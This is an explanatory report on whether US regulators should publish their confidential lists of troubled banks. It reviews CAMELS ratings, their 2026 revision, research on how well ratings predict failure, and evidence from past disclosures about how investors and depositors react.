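# Publishing Regulators' Watchlists of Troubled Firms: Market Discipline, Bank Runs and Outcomes

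## What a problem list is and why it is kept secret

A problem list, or watchlist, is a supervisor's list of the firms it judges most likely to fail or do harm. The best known belongs to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits. Every quarter the FDIC publishes the number of banks on its list but does not name them. People have argued for decades about whether US regulators should name troubled banks. Depositors and investors would like to know if their bank is weak, but if a regulator names it, customers may withdraw so much money that a bank with a fair chance of recovery fails. Regulators of other industries face similar choices, as do those who want to grade the developers of artificial intelligence on safety.

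### Deposits, insurance and supervision

A bank takes money from depositors and lends most of it to borrowers such as home buyers and businesses. These borrowers take years to repay, but many depositors can withdraw their money at any time. If enough of them do, the bank has to sell assets, sometimes at a loss. Losses first reduce the bank's capital, which is the owners' stake in the business. If losses exceed the capital, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

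Deposit insurance covers part of what depositors could lose. The FDIC insures up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank, for each category of account ownership. *FDIC says insured banks earned $84.8 billion in the third quarter* (Foster, 2026) gives the example of a single-owner account holding $400,000. If the bank failed, the owner could lose some of the $150,000 above the limit. Uninsured deposits are a large part of the system. *FDIC-Insured Banks' Q3 Earnings Grow Y/Y, Asset Quality Holds Steady* (Shah, 2026) reports total deposits of $20.9 trillion at the end of September 2026 and an insurance fund of $163.5 billion, or 1.50 percent of insured deposits. These figures imply that about $10.9 trillion, a little over half of all deposits, is insured.

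Uninsured depositors, other lenders and shareholders all have a reason to watch their bank. Market discipline is the pressure they put on a firm by charging more or leaving as its risk rises. In a bank run, depositors withdraw because they expect others to withdraw, which can cause a bank to fail when it would otherwise have survived. When deposits are leaving a bank, an observer cannot easily tell whether the cause is market discipline or a run.

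The government monitors banks itself rather than relying on depositors to do it. A supervisor is a public agency that examines individual firms from the inside and can order them to change, unlike an agency that only writes rules. Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the FDIC, the Federal Reserve, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. A fourth supervises credit unions. Together they grade more than 8,500 institutions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

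### How a bank enters and leaves the list

Imagine a bank with $900 million in assets that has lent heavily against office buildings. Federal rules generally require a full on-site examination every 12 months, but allow smaller banks in good health to go 18 months. In September 2026, the agencies raised the size limit for the 18-month interval from $3 billion in assets to $6 billion (STL.News, *Fed Eases Examination Rules for Community Banks*, 2026). Sanneh (2026) reports in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* that up to 188 banks may qualify as a result. The bank in this example was already below the old limit. When its borrowers' tenants start to move out, its last full examination may therefore be well over a year old, though supervisors also monitor the bank from their offices between visits.

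When the examiners return, they look at the competence of management, the quality of the loans and the bank's compliance with the law. They then grade the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on six components, whose initials spell CAMELS. The imaginary bank might come out like this:

| Component | What examiners assess | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Whether the owners' money could absorb unexpected losses | 3 |
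| Asset quality | How likely borrowers are to repay, and how well the bank lends | 4 |
| Management | How well directors and executives control the bank's risks | 4 |
| Earnings | Whether profits can support the business and add to capital | 4 |
| Liquidity | Whether the bank can find cash to meet its obligations at reasonable cost | 3 |
| Sensitivity to market risk | How far a change in interest rates or other prices could hurt it | 2 |

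The examiners also give the bank one composite grade. They use their judgment to set it, so it need not match the average of the six grades above, which is 3.3. A Federal Register notice (2026) proposing a new version of the scale states that some components may carry more weight than others, depending on the bank. The notice defines the composite grades by how close the bank is to failing. At a composite of 3, failure "appears unlikely." At 4, it is a distinct possibility unless the bank deals with its problems. At 5, it is highly probable, and the bank needs immediate outside help to remain viable. Suppose the examiners decide that the office loans outweigh everything else and give the bank a 4.

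The FDIC (2026) describes its "Problem Bank List" as the banks with a composite rating of 4 or 5, the two lowest grades, so publishing the names would in effect reveal which banks had received those grades.

Under the proposed definition, a rating of 4 calls in most cases for formal enforcement action, meaning a legally binding order or agreement to correct problems. These actions have been public since 1989–90. An order might require the imaginary bank to raise capital or to stop lending against offices. Examiners can also issue a milder "matter requiring attention," which tells a bank to fix a weakness. According to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026), an OCC and FDIC rule in force since November 2, 2026 limits these to actual violations of banking law and to imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause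 material financial harm to the bank or a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. Examiners may still point out lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations," which do not require the bank to do anything. OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026) presents the change as a way to focus examiners and banks on material financial risks.

A low grade affects a bank even though nobody outside knows of it. A bank that loses its "well managed" status, which depends partly on the composite and management grades, may need prior approval for expansion that previously required none. The Federal Register notice also cites a 2017 study by Kupiec and colleagues, which attempted to control for other factors and found that downgraded banks increased their lending much more slowly than others. Any test of publication has to separate the effect of naming a bank publicly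 from the effect the confidential grade already had.

The imaginary bank can leave the list in three ways. If it raises capital and works through its bad loans, examiners may upgrade it to a 3 or better. A stronger bank may buy it. Or the authorities may close it, in which case, Foster notes, the FDIC usually tries to arrange a sale to a healthy bank. The published count doesn't separate these outcomes. Between June and September 2026 the list shrank by eight banks, with new arrivals offsetting some of the departures. Shah reports that four banks failed and 31 merged with other banks over the same three months, but those figures cover all insured banks, listed or not. Nobody can tell from these totals alone how many of the banks that left the list had recovered.

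### The 2026 revision of the scale

The CAMELS scale dates from 1979. It had five components until 1996, when sensitivity to market risk became the sixth. The scale belongs to the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the federal agencies and state supervisors agree on common standards. In May 2026 the council proposed the scale's first major revision in 30 years.

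The proposal deals mainly with the management grade, which banks had complained counted for too much. The agencies analyzed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that management had been the most influential component, particularly in recent years. The Federal Register notice would delete an instruction to give management "special consideration" in the composite. Weak risk management would generally earn a 3 or worse only if it resulted in material financial risk to the bank, though unreliable financial reporting or serious lawbreaking could still bring a low grade. A composite of 4 would require "deficient" financial performance.

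None of this would help the imaginary bank, whose loans have already gone bad, but a bank with poor controls and good profits might stay off the list until losses appeared. In the notice, the agencies acknowledge that managers may neglect practices that no longer drive their grade, and that the grades could become less informative, although they consider that unlikely and expect the costs to be modest. Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reported that banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected that "material financial risk" had no clear legal meaning.

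On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC (2026) announced a final revision of the CAMELS rating scale, which keeps the scale's basic structure and focuses the grades on factors that materially affect a bank's condition. The council can only recommend the revision, so each agency has to adopt it separately. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). Its examiners will keep using the existing scale until it adopts changes.

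The council also claims that the revision improves the "transparency" of ratings. In the May notice, that word means clearer criteria for the banks that receive the grades, not public disclosure of the grades.

### How long the list has been

The FDIC publishes the number of banks on its problem list in the Quarterly Banking Profile, a summary of the industry's results that appears about 55 days after each quarter ends. The list was longest during the savings-and-loan crisis, when hundreds of mortgage lenders collapsed in the 1980s and early 1990s. At the end of 1987 it included about 1,575 banks, roughly a tenth of those with FDIC insurance. It peaked again after the financial crisis of 2008, at 888 in March 2011. The industry had nearly halved since 1987, to about 7,600 institutions, so the share on the list was if anything higher, at nearly 12 percent.

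The list is now short. The reporter Pete Schroeder put it at 57 banks in the third quarter of 2025. The number rose to 60 by the end of that year, then fell to 54 in the first quarter of 2026, or 1.3 percent of all banks. The FDIC considers 1 to 2 percent normal outside a crisis. S&P Global (2026) reported 47 for the second quarter, the fewest since 2023. By the end of September the number had fallen to 39, or 0.9 percent of 4,205 institutions.

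Banks can face substantial risk even when the list is short. In the quarter when the count fell from 47 to 39, banks' unrealized losses on securities, meaning the fall in value of bonds they still hold, rose by almost half to $486 billion. If the agencies adopt the new scale, future counts will be harder to compare with past ones, because fewer banks may be rated 4 even if none has become sounder. People can also misread the total. Protos' *US banks face $486 billion in unrealized losses* (2026) described 39 as below the FDIC's "crisis" band, but that band is the one for normal times. The FDIC stopped publishing the listed banks' combined assets in 2025.

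### Who sees the grade

Examiners disclose the composite and component grades to the bank's directors and senior managers. Supervisory agencies also see the grades, but depositors, shareholders, other lenders and the press do not.

The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal records, but its eighth exemption allows agencies to withhold reports on the examination or condition of financial institutions, though it does not require them to. The prohibition on disclosure comes from the agencies' own regulations, which treat examination reports and ratings as confidential supervisory information that remains the agency's property even when the bank holds a copy. A bank may share this information with its directors and staff and, where necessary, with advisers such as outside lawyers and auditors, but it needs permission to share it with anyone else. In 2005 the agencies reminded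 banks that they may not disclose their ratings to insurers, some of whom had been asking for them before they would sell liability cover to a bank's directors.

The ban therefore applies to banks as well as regulators. A bank with the top grade of 1 may not advertise it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) points out that a bank that believes it deserved a better grade generally cannot challenge the decision in public.

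### The two cases

Supporters and opponents of publishing the list both expect outsiders to react when a bank is named. They disagree about whether that reaction would match the bank's actual condition, and about what bankers and supervisors would do once they knew the public could see the list.

Defenders of secrecy argue that publishing the list would turn a warning into a cause of failure. They say that most banks rated 4 have not failed and may not, but that a depositor with $400,000 in one of them has little to gain by waiting to find out. The stigma of being named would also make new capital and funding more expensive just when the bank needed them. The rating may be many months old, and it is an opinion that a frightened public might treat as a certainty. Examiners also rely on bankers to be candid. If bankers knew that speaking frankly could lead to bad publicity, they might say less,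 and examiners might hesitate to give the rating at all. Defenders of secrecy therefore expect publication to cause withdrawals even from banks that could have survived, fewer recoveries and less honest ratings.

Supporters of publication point out that supervisors know things about banks that balance sheets do not show, while people with uninsured money at stake have to guess. If investors and large depositors could see the grades, they could charge weak banks more and strong banks less, and managers would have a reason to correct problems before an examiner gave them a 4. Secrecy also protects supervisors who let an insolvent bank stay open, a practice known as forbearance. They can do so for years without explaining why, and the losses may grow in the meantime. If this argument is right, outsiders should react mainly to new and accurate information in a listing, banks should fix their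 problems sooner, and supervisors should act earlier. The argument also requires the grades to contain information that outsiders could not have learned from public accounts.

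## How well supervisors' ratings predict failure, and what they add to public data

Publishing the problem list can inform outsiders only if the list is accurate and adds to what they already know. If examiners graded banks purely on their published capital ratios, for instance, the list might predict failures well but add no new information. At a Columbia University conference, Tomy (2026) discussed two recent papers on confidential ratings, noting that one examines whether the ratings identify failing banks and the other whether they contain private information.

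### How many failing banks were on the list

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations of US commercial banks from 2000 to 2023. The records cover about 10,000 banks, of which around 550 failed. The table shows how composite ratings were distributed as banks approached failure.

| Composite rating | All banks | Failing banks, last five years | Failing banks, last year |
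|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 57% | 46% | 6% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% | 70% |
| **4 or 5 (on the problem list)** | **3%** | **37%** | **87%** |

In the last year before failure, 87 percent of ratings were low enough to put the bank on the problem list. Over the last five years, only 37 percent were that low, and about half were still a 1 or a 2. The five-year figures include the final year, so the share in the first four years must have been below 37 percent.

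Correia and colleagues also measured how well the ratings separate failing banks from survivors. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen failing bank as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. They compared the ratings with a model that used only public accounts, including income, reliance on expensive funding and loan growth. To imitate a real forecast, they fitted each model on earlier years and tested it on later ones.

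| When the bank fails | Ratings alone | Public accounts alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| In two to three years | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| In four to five years | 0.656 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

Ratings predict failure slightly better than public accounts over one year and clearly worse over longer periods. Four to five years ahead, loan growth alone predicts failure better than the rating does. The banks that had expanded their lending fastest were the most likely to fail over the next five years, but examiners gave them only slightly worse grades than other banks. In slides on the same research, also titled *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) call the ratings "reactive, rather than proactive." They suggest that supervisors may underestimate the risks of a boom, as investors do, or may hesitate to restrain a growing,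 profitable bank because a mistake would cause economic and political harm.

The high score at one year calls for some caution, because supervisors help cause the failures that their ratings predict. A modern bank usually fails when the authorities decide to close it, and an agency that rates a bank 5 may already be preparing to do so. However, Correia and colleagues report in a revised version of the paper that closures typically rest on hard figures for the bank's equity, so the decision isn't arbitrary. Supervision can also make ratings look less accurate than they were, since a bank that examiners correctly judged to be in danger may survive because they forced it to raise capital.

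A year's warning may be enough for a depositor who can withdraw at any time. An investor buying a bank's five-year bond would learn more from the bank's loan growth than from the watchlist.

### Why most of the named banks would survive

Even an accurate list consists mainly of banks that do not fail in the following year. Suppose a country has 4,200 banks, about as many as the United States has now, and 40 of them are on a problem list. Over the next year eight banks fail, and six of those, or 75 percent, were on the list. The other 34 listed banks, or 85 percent of the list, survive the year.

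The two figures for this list differ so much because failures are rare. The 34 false alarms are less than 1 percent of the 4,192 banks that survived. A listed bank was about 300 times as likely to fail as an unlisted one, but it was still far more likely to survive than to fail.

These invented numbers are close to the historical ones. Correia and colleagues found that a model based on ratings could identify about 75 percent of the banks that would fail within a year while wrongly flagging less than 1 percent of the others. To identify nearly 90 percent, it had to flag around 5 percent of the others. In the imaginary country, that would mean naming about 210 sound banks to catch one more failure.

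The problem list also combines banks rated 4 and banks rated 5, which fail at very different rates. About 6 percent of banks rated 4 failed within the next three years, compared with 30 percent of banks rated 5. Over one year, banks rated 4 were about 2 percentage points more likely to fail than banks rated 1, and banks rated 5 were about 19 points more likely. A published list that gave only names would hide this difference, and customers of a bank rated 4 might react as if it were rated 5.

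Isaac, a former FDIC chairman who opposes publishing the ratings, writes that roughly half of banks rated 5 eventually recover. Examiners give low ratings partly so that banks will fix their problems, so not every recovery means the examiners were wrong. For a depositor deciding whether to withdraw, though, a listed bank's odds of survival matter more than the reason it might survive.

### What ratings add to public accounts

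An outsider who could see the ratings would also have the public accounts, so the ratings are useful only for what they add to those accounts. Adding them improves the AUC only slightly, but it makes a much larger difference among the banks that look riskiest. Correia and colleagues looked at results with the threshold set so high that the model flags only a tenth of the banks that will fail within a year. About 30 percent of the flagged banks went on to fail when the model used public accounts alone, compared with 28 percent when it used ratings alone and 50 percent when it used both. Ratings and accounts evidently contain different information about banks close to failure. For failures four to five years away, adding the ratings made almost no difference on this measure.

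In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tested how well outsiders could predict supervisors' ratings. They studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, between 2005 and 2023. The Federal Reserve grades these companies on a separate scale of 1 to 5, so the study doesn't directly cover the CAMELS ratings behind the problem list. Their model explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings using financial statements, share prices where available, and the company's previous rating.

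The model explains 70 to 80 percent of a rating, but it uses the previous rating, which is confidential. An outsider without it would presumably predict the new rating less well, so the public share is probably smaller. The unexplained part is closer to the new information from the latest examination than to all the information that is kept confidential.

Some of that unexplained part appears to be real information. The gap between the predicted and actual rating averaged 0.22 of a grade. It was about 12 percent smaller when examiners worked off site and about 15 percent smaller when their office was more than 50 miles away, as one would expect if examiners learn things by visiting a bank and talking to its managers. The gap was also about a fifth smaller for companies with publicly traded shares, which outsiders already know more about.

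Another part of a rating reflects the examiner. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that when an examiner had rated other companies one grade more harshly than their model predicted, the examiner's rating of the company at hand was about a quarter of a grade worse. Harshness also varied over time. At its low point, during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, ratings were on average 0.28 of a grade more lenient than the model predicted, while in 2014 they were 0.08 harsher. If regulators published the ratings, readers could not tell from a single number how much came from the bank and how much from the examiner or the year.

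The paper also reports that companies rated one grade worse than predicted later reduced their assets by 5.9 percent. Beyhaghi and colleagues take this as evidence that the unexpected part of the rating contains information, since the effect remains after they adjust for how harsh each examiner usually is. However, a bad rating brings restrictions and pressure from supervisors whether or not it is correct, and these could also make a company shrink.

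### Whether investors already knew

If investors already know what examiners know, a bank's rating should not predict how its share and bond prices move after an examination. Several early studies suggested that investors did know. In one study of the interest rates that 58 banks paid on large deposits in the mid-1980s, ratings explained little that market measures of risk did not.

DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (1998), in *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors*, used a more precise method and reached a different conclusion. They studied large national banks from 1989 to 1995, and first separated the part of each rating that public data could not explain. Suppose a bank's accounts suggest a 60 percent chance of a 2, a 30 percent chance of a 3 and a 10 percent chance of a 4. The expected rating is

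0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.5.

If the examiners give the bank a 4, the difference of 1.5 is their private bad news. DeYoung and colleagues tested whether this difference predicted later changes in the extra interest that investors demanded on the parent company's subordinated debt, meaning bonds repaid only after depositors and most other creditors. These investors have good reason to watch for failure because they are among the first to lose money.

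The private part of the rating predicted these changes, and investors took several months to absorb it. Lopez (1999) puts the delay at about six months in a survey of the research, *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions*. Examiners' private information was more likely to be bad news than good, perhaps because managers announce good news themselves. The banks in the study were among the most closely watched in the country, and DeYoung and colleagues expected examinations of small banks to reveal more new information.

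Share prices show a similar pattern. Berger and Davies (1994), in *The Information Content of Bank Examinations*, found that downgrades revealed substantial bad news about banks. DeYoung and colleagues note that the same research detected no movement in share prices after upgrades. The ratings were secret, so investors must have learned the news another way. Berger and Davies suggest that it came partly through the banks' quarterly accounts, because examiners make a bank admit its losses, which then appear in its next report. Some of what publication would reveal therefore reaches investors anyway, and the gain from publishing would be that they learn it weeks or months sooner.

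In a 1991 article, Simons and Cross examined whether shareholders anticipated bank downgrades. They studied 22 holding companies whose main bank was downgraded to a supervisory rating of 4 or 5 between 1981 and 1987. In the year before the downgrade, the companies' cumulative abnormal return, the part not explained by movements in the wider market, averaged about minus 9 percent, which was not statistically different from zero. Ten of the 22 companies had generally positive returns. Simons and Cross concluded that shareholders had failed to anticipate the downgrades.

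The share-price test is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Judging by the reported statistics, it could have detected only an average shortfall of more than 50 percent, so it may have missed some suspicion among shareholders. Simons and Cross also checked whether directors and officers at the 12 companies whose shares had lagged were buying or selling their company's stock in the six months before the downgrade. Insiders were clearly buying at six companies and clearly selling at only three. Apparently even many of the people running these banks did not know how bad their loans were until the examiners arrived.

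Lopez cites research in which supervisors' assessments predicted banks' future performance much less accurately than market assessments did, so examiners are not better judges than investors in general. Supervisors and bondholders care mainly about whether a bank will fail, while shareholders also care about how much it will earn. Examiners have the clearest advantage over outsiders when the news is bad and the bank has no traded shares or bonds. A published rating would be most informative about such banks, but its readers would mostly be depositors rather than professional investors.

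The 2026 revision of the CAMELS scale could reduce this advantage if it gives management less weight, since examiners judging management rely heavily on things that accounts do not show. Ratings that follow measurable figures more closely may be more consistent, but outsiders would learn less from them.

### How quickly a rating goes out of date

A rating describes a bank on the day of its examination, while new public accounts appear every quarter. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, tested how soon this difference matters. They compared the ratings of 9,880 banks at the end of 1987, when the scale still had five components, with a model based on seven ratios from the banks' public accounts. They then counted how many of the failures between April 1988 and March 1990 were among the tenth of banks that each method ranked riskiest.

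| Date of the accounts behind the rating | Failures in the worst-rated tenth | Failures in the riskiest tenth by public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1987 | 89% | 87% |
| Third or fourth quarter | 88% | 87% |
| Second to fourth quarters | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 73% | 86% |
| All ratings, however old | 74% | 88% |
| Only those from 1986 or earlier | 59% | 95% |

Fresh ratings predicted failure slightly better than the model based on public data, but ratings did clearly worse than the model once the sample included some that were three quarters old. Cole and Gunther concluded that a rating from an examination more than two quarters old is usually a poorer guide to a bank's survival than its latest accounts.

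Some of the ratings in the table are older than they could be today. Many banks went several years without an examination in the late 1980s, and Congress responded in 1991 by requiring regular ones. Supervisors also examine weak banks more often. Correia and colleagues found that examinations were 177 days apart on average for banks in their last year before failure, compared with 415 days for all banks. A bank on the problem list is therefore likely to have a fairly recent grade. Grades are more likely to be out of date for banks that are off the list because of a good grade from more than a year ago. There will be more of these banks because the agencies decided in September 2026 to let more banks go 18 months between examinations.

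An old rating can still be useful alongside other information. Lopez describes a 1999 study by Hirtle and Lopez which found that the private information from an examination continued to provide some information about a bank's condition for six to 12 quarters. Hirtle and Lopez asked whether an old rating added anything to new accounts, so their finding does not contradict Cole and Gunther, who asked whether the old rating was better than the new accounts.

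Examiners also make the public accounts more accurate. Correia and colleagues found that banks often correct their accounts just after an examination. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30 percent chance of revising its equity downward and a 2 percent chance of revising it upward. These corrections can account for up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. A model based on public accounts might therefore predict failure less accurately if nobody examined the banks.

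### Silicon Valley Bank and the case for abolishing the list

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a large California lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 without having been on the problem list. Correia and colleagues, citing the Federal Reserve's own review, report that its composite rating was 2, or "satisfactory." A downgrade to 3 would not have put it on the list either.

Kenneth Thomas, who has urged the FDIC for more than 20 years to disclose CAMELS ratings, argued in *American Banker* in 2024 that the problem list was so flawed that the agency should abolish it. Three banks that were not on the list failed in 2023, with more than $500 billion in combined assets, and cost the FDIC $35 billion. The banks on the list at the end of 2022 had assets of $47.5 billion, and adding the three would have raised the total to $579 billion. Thomas blames examiners for concentrating on capital,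 the first component of CAMELS, and neglecting the last two, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. He suggests reversing the order to "SLEMAC."

Thomas also points to what he considers a large false alarm. At the end of 2021, the combined assets of listed banks jumped to $170 billion even though the number of banks fell. He infers that the FDIC had added a bank with more than $100 billion in assets. The unnamed bank left the list in late 2022 without failing, but that is weak evidence that listing it was a mistake, since it may have corrected its problems while it was listed. Nobody could make the same calculation now, because the FDIC no longer publishes the listed banks' total assets.

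The three missed failures are a more serious objection. The 87 percent figure counts every bank equally, and the large majority of the roughly 550 failures were small banks, so three misses hardly affect it. But those three banks mattered more to the financial system than hundreds of the others combined. A list can therefore include most failing banks and still miss most of failing banks' assets.

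Examinations a year or so apart are much better suited to catching slow failures than sudden ones, which helps explain the misses. In the typical case that Correia and colleagues describe, loans go bad gradually, income falls, and equity shrinks by about 7 percent of assets over five years. Examiners who read loan files have several chances to notice, and sudden withdrawals very rarely come before the decision to close the bank. SVB's losses came instead from bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. Much of that loss did not appear in its reported capital, and once depositors became afraid, they withdrew their money within days.

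But the speed of the run does not fully excuse the rating. In a separate review of the evidence, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) conclude that bank failures, with or without runs, almost always involve weak finances, and that runs rarely brought down strong banks. SVB fits this pattern. An analysis by Guynn, cited in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024), found that the bank was effectively insolvent by September 2022, almost six months before it failed, if its bonds were valued at market prices. The bank's public reports contained the data needed to see this. Supervisors could therefore have known that the bank was vulnerable, though not exactly when depositors would run.

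Thomas is therefore right that the ratings missed an important danger, but abolishing the list would remove a measure that identifies most ordinary failures a year ahead. His alternative, disclosing every bank's CAMELS rating, would not have corrected the error at SVB. If SVB's rating was 2, as Correia and colleagues report, depositors who looked it up would have seen that supervisors considered the bank satisfactory.

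## How investors and depositors react when a troubled bank is named

A published list disciplines weak banks only if it tells outsiders something new and those outsiders have money at risk, which fully insured depositors do not. The outsiders must then do something that costs the bank money, such as selling its shares, charging it more for funds or moving their deposits, and the bank's managers must respond by reducing its risks. If depositors leave too quickly, managers may not have time to do so.

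### How to measure a reaction

A bank's shares may fall on the day a regulator names it simply because the whole market fell. Economists use event studies to separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of the market. They estimate from earlier data how the bank's share price usually moves with the market, then compare its actual movement around the announcement with the movement they would have expected.

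Suppose a bank's shares usually move by 1.2 percent when the market moves by 1 percent. Around the day of an announcement, the figures might look like this:

| Day | Market | Expected change in share | Actual change | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.4% | −1.0% |
| Announcement | −1.0% | −1.2% | −5.0% | −3.8% |
| After | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.2% | −0.2% |

The abnormal returns add up to −5 percent. Researchers include the day before in case the news leaked, and the day after in case some investors were slow to react. They also average the results for many banks, because any one bank might have had other news that day.

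An event study measures only how share prices respond to news that investors did not expect. If the shares barely move, investors may have thought the news unimportant, or they may have already known it. Because the method relies on share prices, it does not measure how depositors react.

### The 1976 leak

In January 1976, the *Washington Post* reported that Citibank and Chase Manhattan, two of the largest banks in the United States, were on a government list of problem banks. The story ran on the front page under a six-column headline, according to *Time* magazine. Citibank's chairman, Walter Wriston, flew back early from Jamaica, and David Rockefeller of Chase got on the telephone as soon as he returned from Maine. Both wanted to issue rebuttals immediately.

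The list consisted of banks whose criticized assets equaled at least 65 percent of their adjusted capital. Criticized assets are mostly loans that examiners have doubts about. The Comptroller's office, which supervised both banks, denied that this was a problem list, and meeting the threshold did not mean a bank was likely to fail. A bank with $100 million of adjusted capital and $65 million of criticized loans would be on the list. If it lost a fifth of the money in those loans, it would still have $87 million of capital. The ratio also excludes earnings and access to cash, which both count toward a bank's composite rating today.

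Some of the information that reached the public was old. The Federal Reserve's *Chairman Arthur F. Burns statement regarding Washington Post article* (1976) concerned a report on an examination of Chase made 18 months earlier, in July 1974. The bank's latest accounts would have been a better guide to its condition by the standard Cole and Gunther later proposed.

Both banks survived, but the episode is a poor test of what happens when a regulator publishes its own list. A regulator that does so confirms the list's contents, whereas in 1976 the public heard the accusation and the official denial almost together. Depositors may also have assumed that the government would never let banks of this size fail, which depositors in a small bank could not have counted on.

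### The disclosure laws of 1989 and 1990

American supervisors had long assumed that depositors would misread bad news. Mathewson (1986), in *From Confidential Supervision to Market Discipline*, quotes a Treasury official who said in a 1955 court case that the public would misunderstand examination reports because it could not judge which criticisms mattered. Banks had to print their balance sheets in local newspapers, but not their income, and Mathewson argues that the purpose was to reassure customers. Regulators became more interested in market discipline as bank failures rose from 42 in 1982 to 79 in 1984.

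Congress went much further during the savings-and-loan crisis, when a 1989 law required regulators to disclose every cease and desist order signed after August 9 of that year. Banks could still avoid publicity by negotiating a "written agreement," an equally binding document that the law did not mention. Congress closed this loophole for agreements signed after November 29, 1990.

These laws came close to publishing the problem list. Of 2,398 formal actions the FDIC took on safety grounds between 1980 and 1995, 89 percent were against banks with one of the two lowest ratings. About a third of the problem banks that received such an action failed. Outsiders could also read what the supervisor had ordered the bank to do, which a list of names would not have shown.

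Jordan, Peek and Rosengren (1999), in *The Impact of Greater Bank Disclosure Amidst a Banking Crisis*, studied how investors and depositors responded to news of formal actions against banks. They searched news archives for the day the public first heard of each action taken between 1989 and 1994 against a bank with at least $300 million in assets, and found dates for 49 publicly traded holding companies. They excluded companies that had other major news at the same time and a few whose shares were nearly worthless or rarely traded, which left 35.

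#### Share prices

The shares' average abnormal return over three days was about −5 percent, or slightly more than −4 percent after allowing for movements in other bank shares. About a month after the announcement, the shares had trailed the market by roughly 8 percent. They should hardly have moved if confidential ratings mostly repeat what the market already knows, as *CAMEL ratings and the CD market* (Cargill, 1989) had concluded.

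The reaction depended on how much bad news a company had already reported:

| Loss-making quarters in the previous year | Companies | Return over that year, relative to other banks in the region (percentage points) | Three-day abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −24 | −8.4% |
| 1 | 7 | −29 | −7.4% |
| 2 | 14 | −76 | −3.9% |
| 3 | 9 | −73 | −1.4% |
| 4 | 1 | −107 | +4.3% |

Shares of companies that had reported no losses fell by more than 8 percent. For companies with three or four quarters of losses, the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Shares also fell further at companies with relatively high capital, which looked healthier.

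The table implies that shares in the 35 companies had on average trailed those of other banks in their regions by about 60 percentage points in the year before the announcement. Investors had therefore marked down most of these companies heavily before any order was published. The announcement mainly corrected the share prices of those that still looked sound.

Some managers had probably delayed admitting their losses. Jordan and colleagues added up the money each company set aside for bad loans in the year before and the year after the announcement. The quarter of companies whose shares had done worst recorded 62 percent of the total before the announcement, compared with 44 percent for the quarter whose shares had done best. Jordan and colleagues think managers in both groups likely knew about the bad loans and chose when to report them. Some of the loans may have gone bad only later, but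 either way investors learned something from the order that was not in the accounts.

Investors might also have sold because an order burdens the bank with restrictions and extra oversight. If that were the main reason, one would expect the bank's competitors to gain from its difficulties, but Jordan and colleagues found no sign that they did.

#### Other banks

The announcements did not move the share prices of other banks nationally, and their average effect on other banks in the same region was close to zero. These findings are relevant to the worry among opponents of disclosure that naming one bank will frighten people away from sound ones.

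The one clear exception came in October 1989, when Bank of Boston announced that it was negotiating a written agreement and, within a day, Bank of New England admitted that it already had one. These were the first such announcements in New England, where a fall in property prices was damaging many banks. Shares in 22 other banks in the region fell by an average of 2.6 percent. The seven with the most commercial property loans fell by 6.1 percent, while the seven with the fewest hardly moved. Groups of seven are small, but the pattern suggests that investors could judge which criticisms mattered for which banks, contrary to what the Treasury had argued in 1955.

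#### Deposits

Bank runs are the greater fear, and the results on them are reassuring but less precise. Jordan and colleagues used the banks' quarterly reports to calculate how deposits changed in the quarter of the announcement.

| Type of deposit | Average change |
|---|---|
| Transaction accounts | +1.8% |
| Savings accounts | −2.6% |
| Small time deposits | +0.4% |
| Large time deposits | −10.3% |
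| **All deposits** | **−1.7%** |

A time deposit is money that a customer leaves at the bank for a fixed term. Large time deposits, those of $100,000 or more, account for most of the total decline. Their owners had the most reason to worry because deposit insurance was then limited to $100,000. The banks don't appear to have offered customers more interest to stay, since their deposit rates fell slightly over the quarter.

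Only three of the 35 companies lost more than a tenth of their deposits. The largest loss was 20 percent, at a company whose largest depositor had left because the depositor's new parent company wanted the money. The other two lost about 11 and 12 percent and cut the rates they paid on the accounts that were shrinking, whereas a bank facing a run would normally raise them.

### How far the 1989–90 evidence goes

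Quarterly figures could miss a short run if depositors withdrew money and returned it a week later, before the bank's next report. If the announcement came late in the quarter, there would also be little time for withdrawals to appear. Jordan and colleagues did not compare these deposit changes with those at banks that had received no order, so some of the 10 percent fall in large time deposits might have happened anyway.

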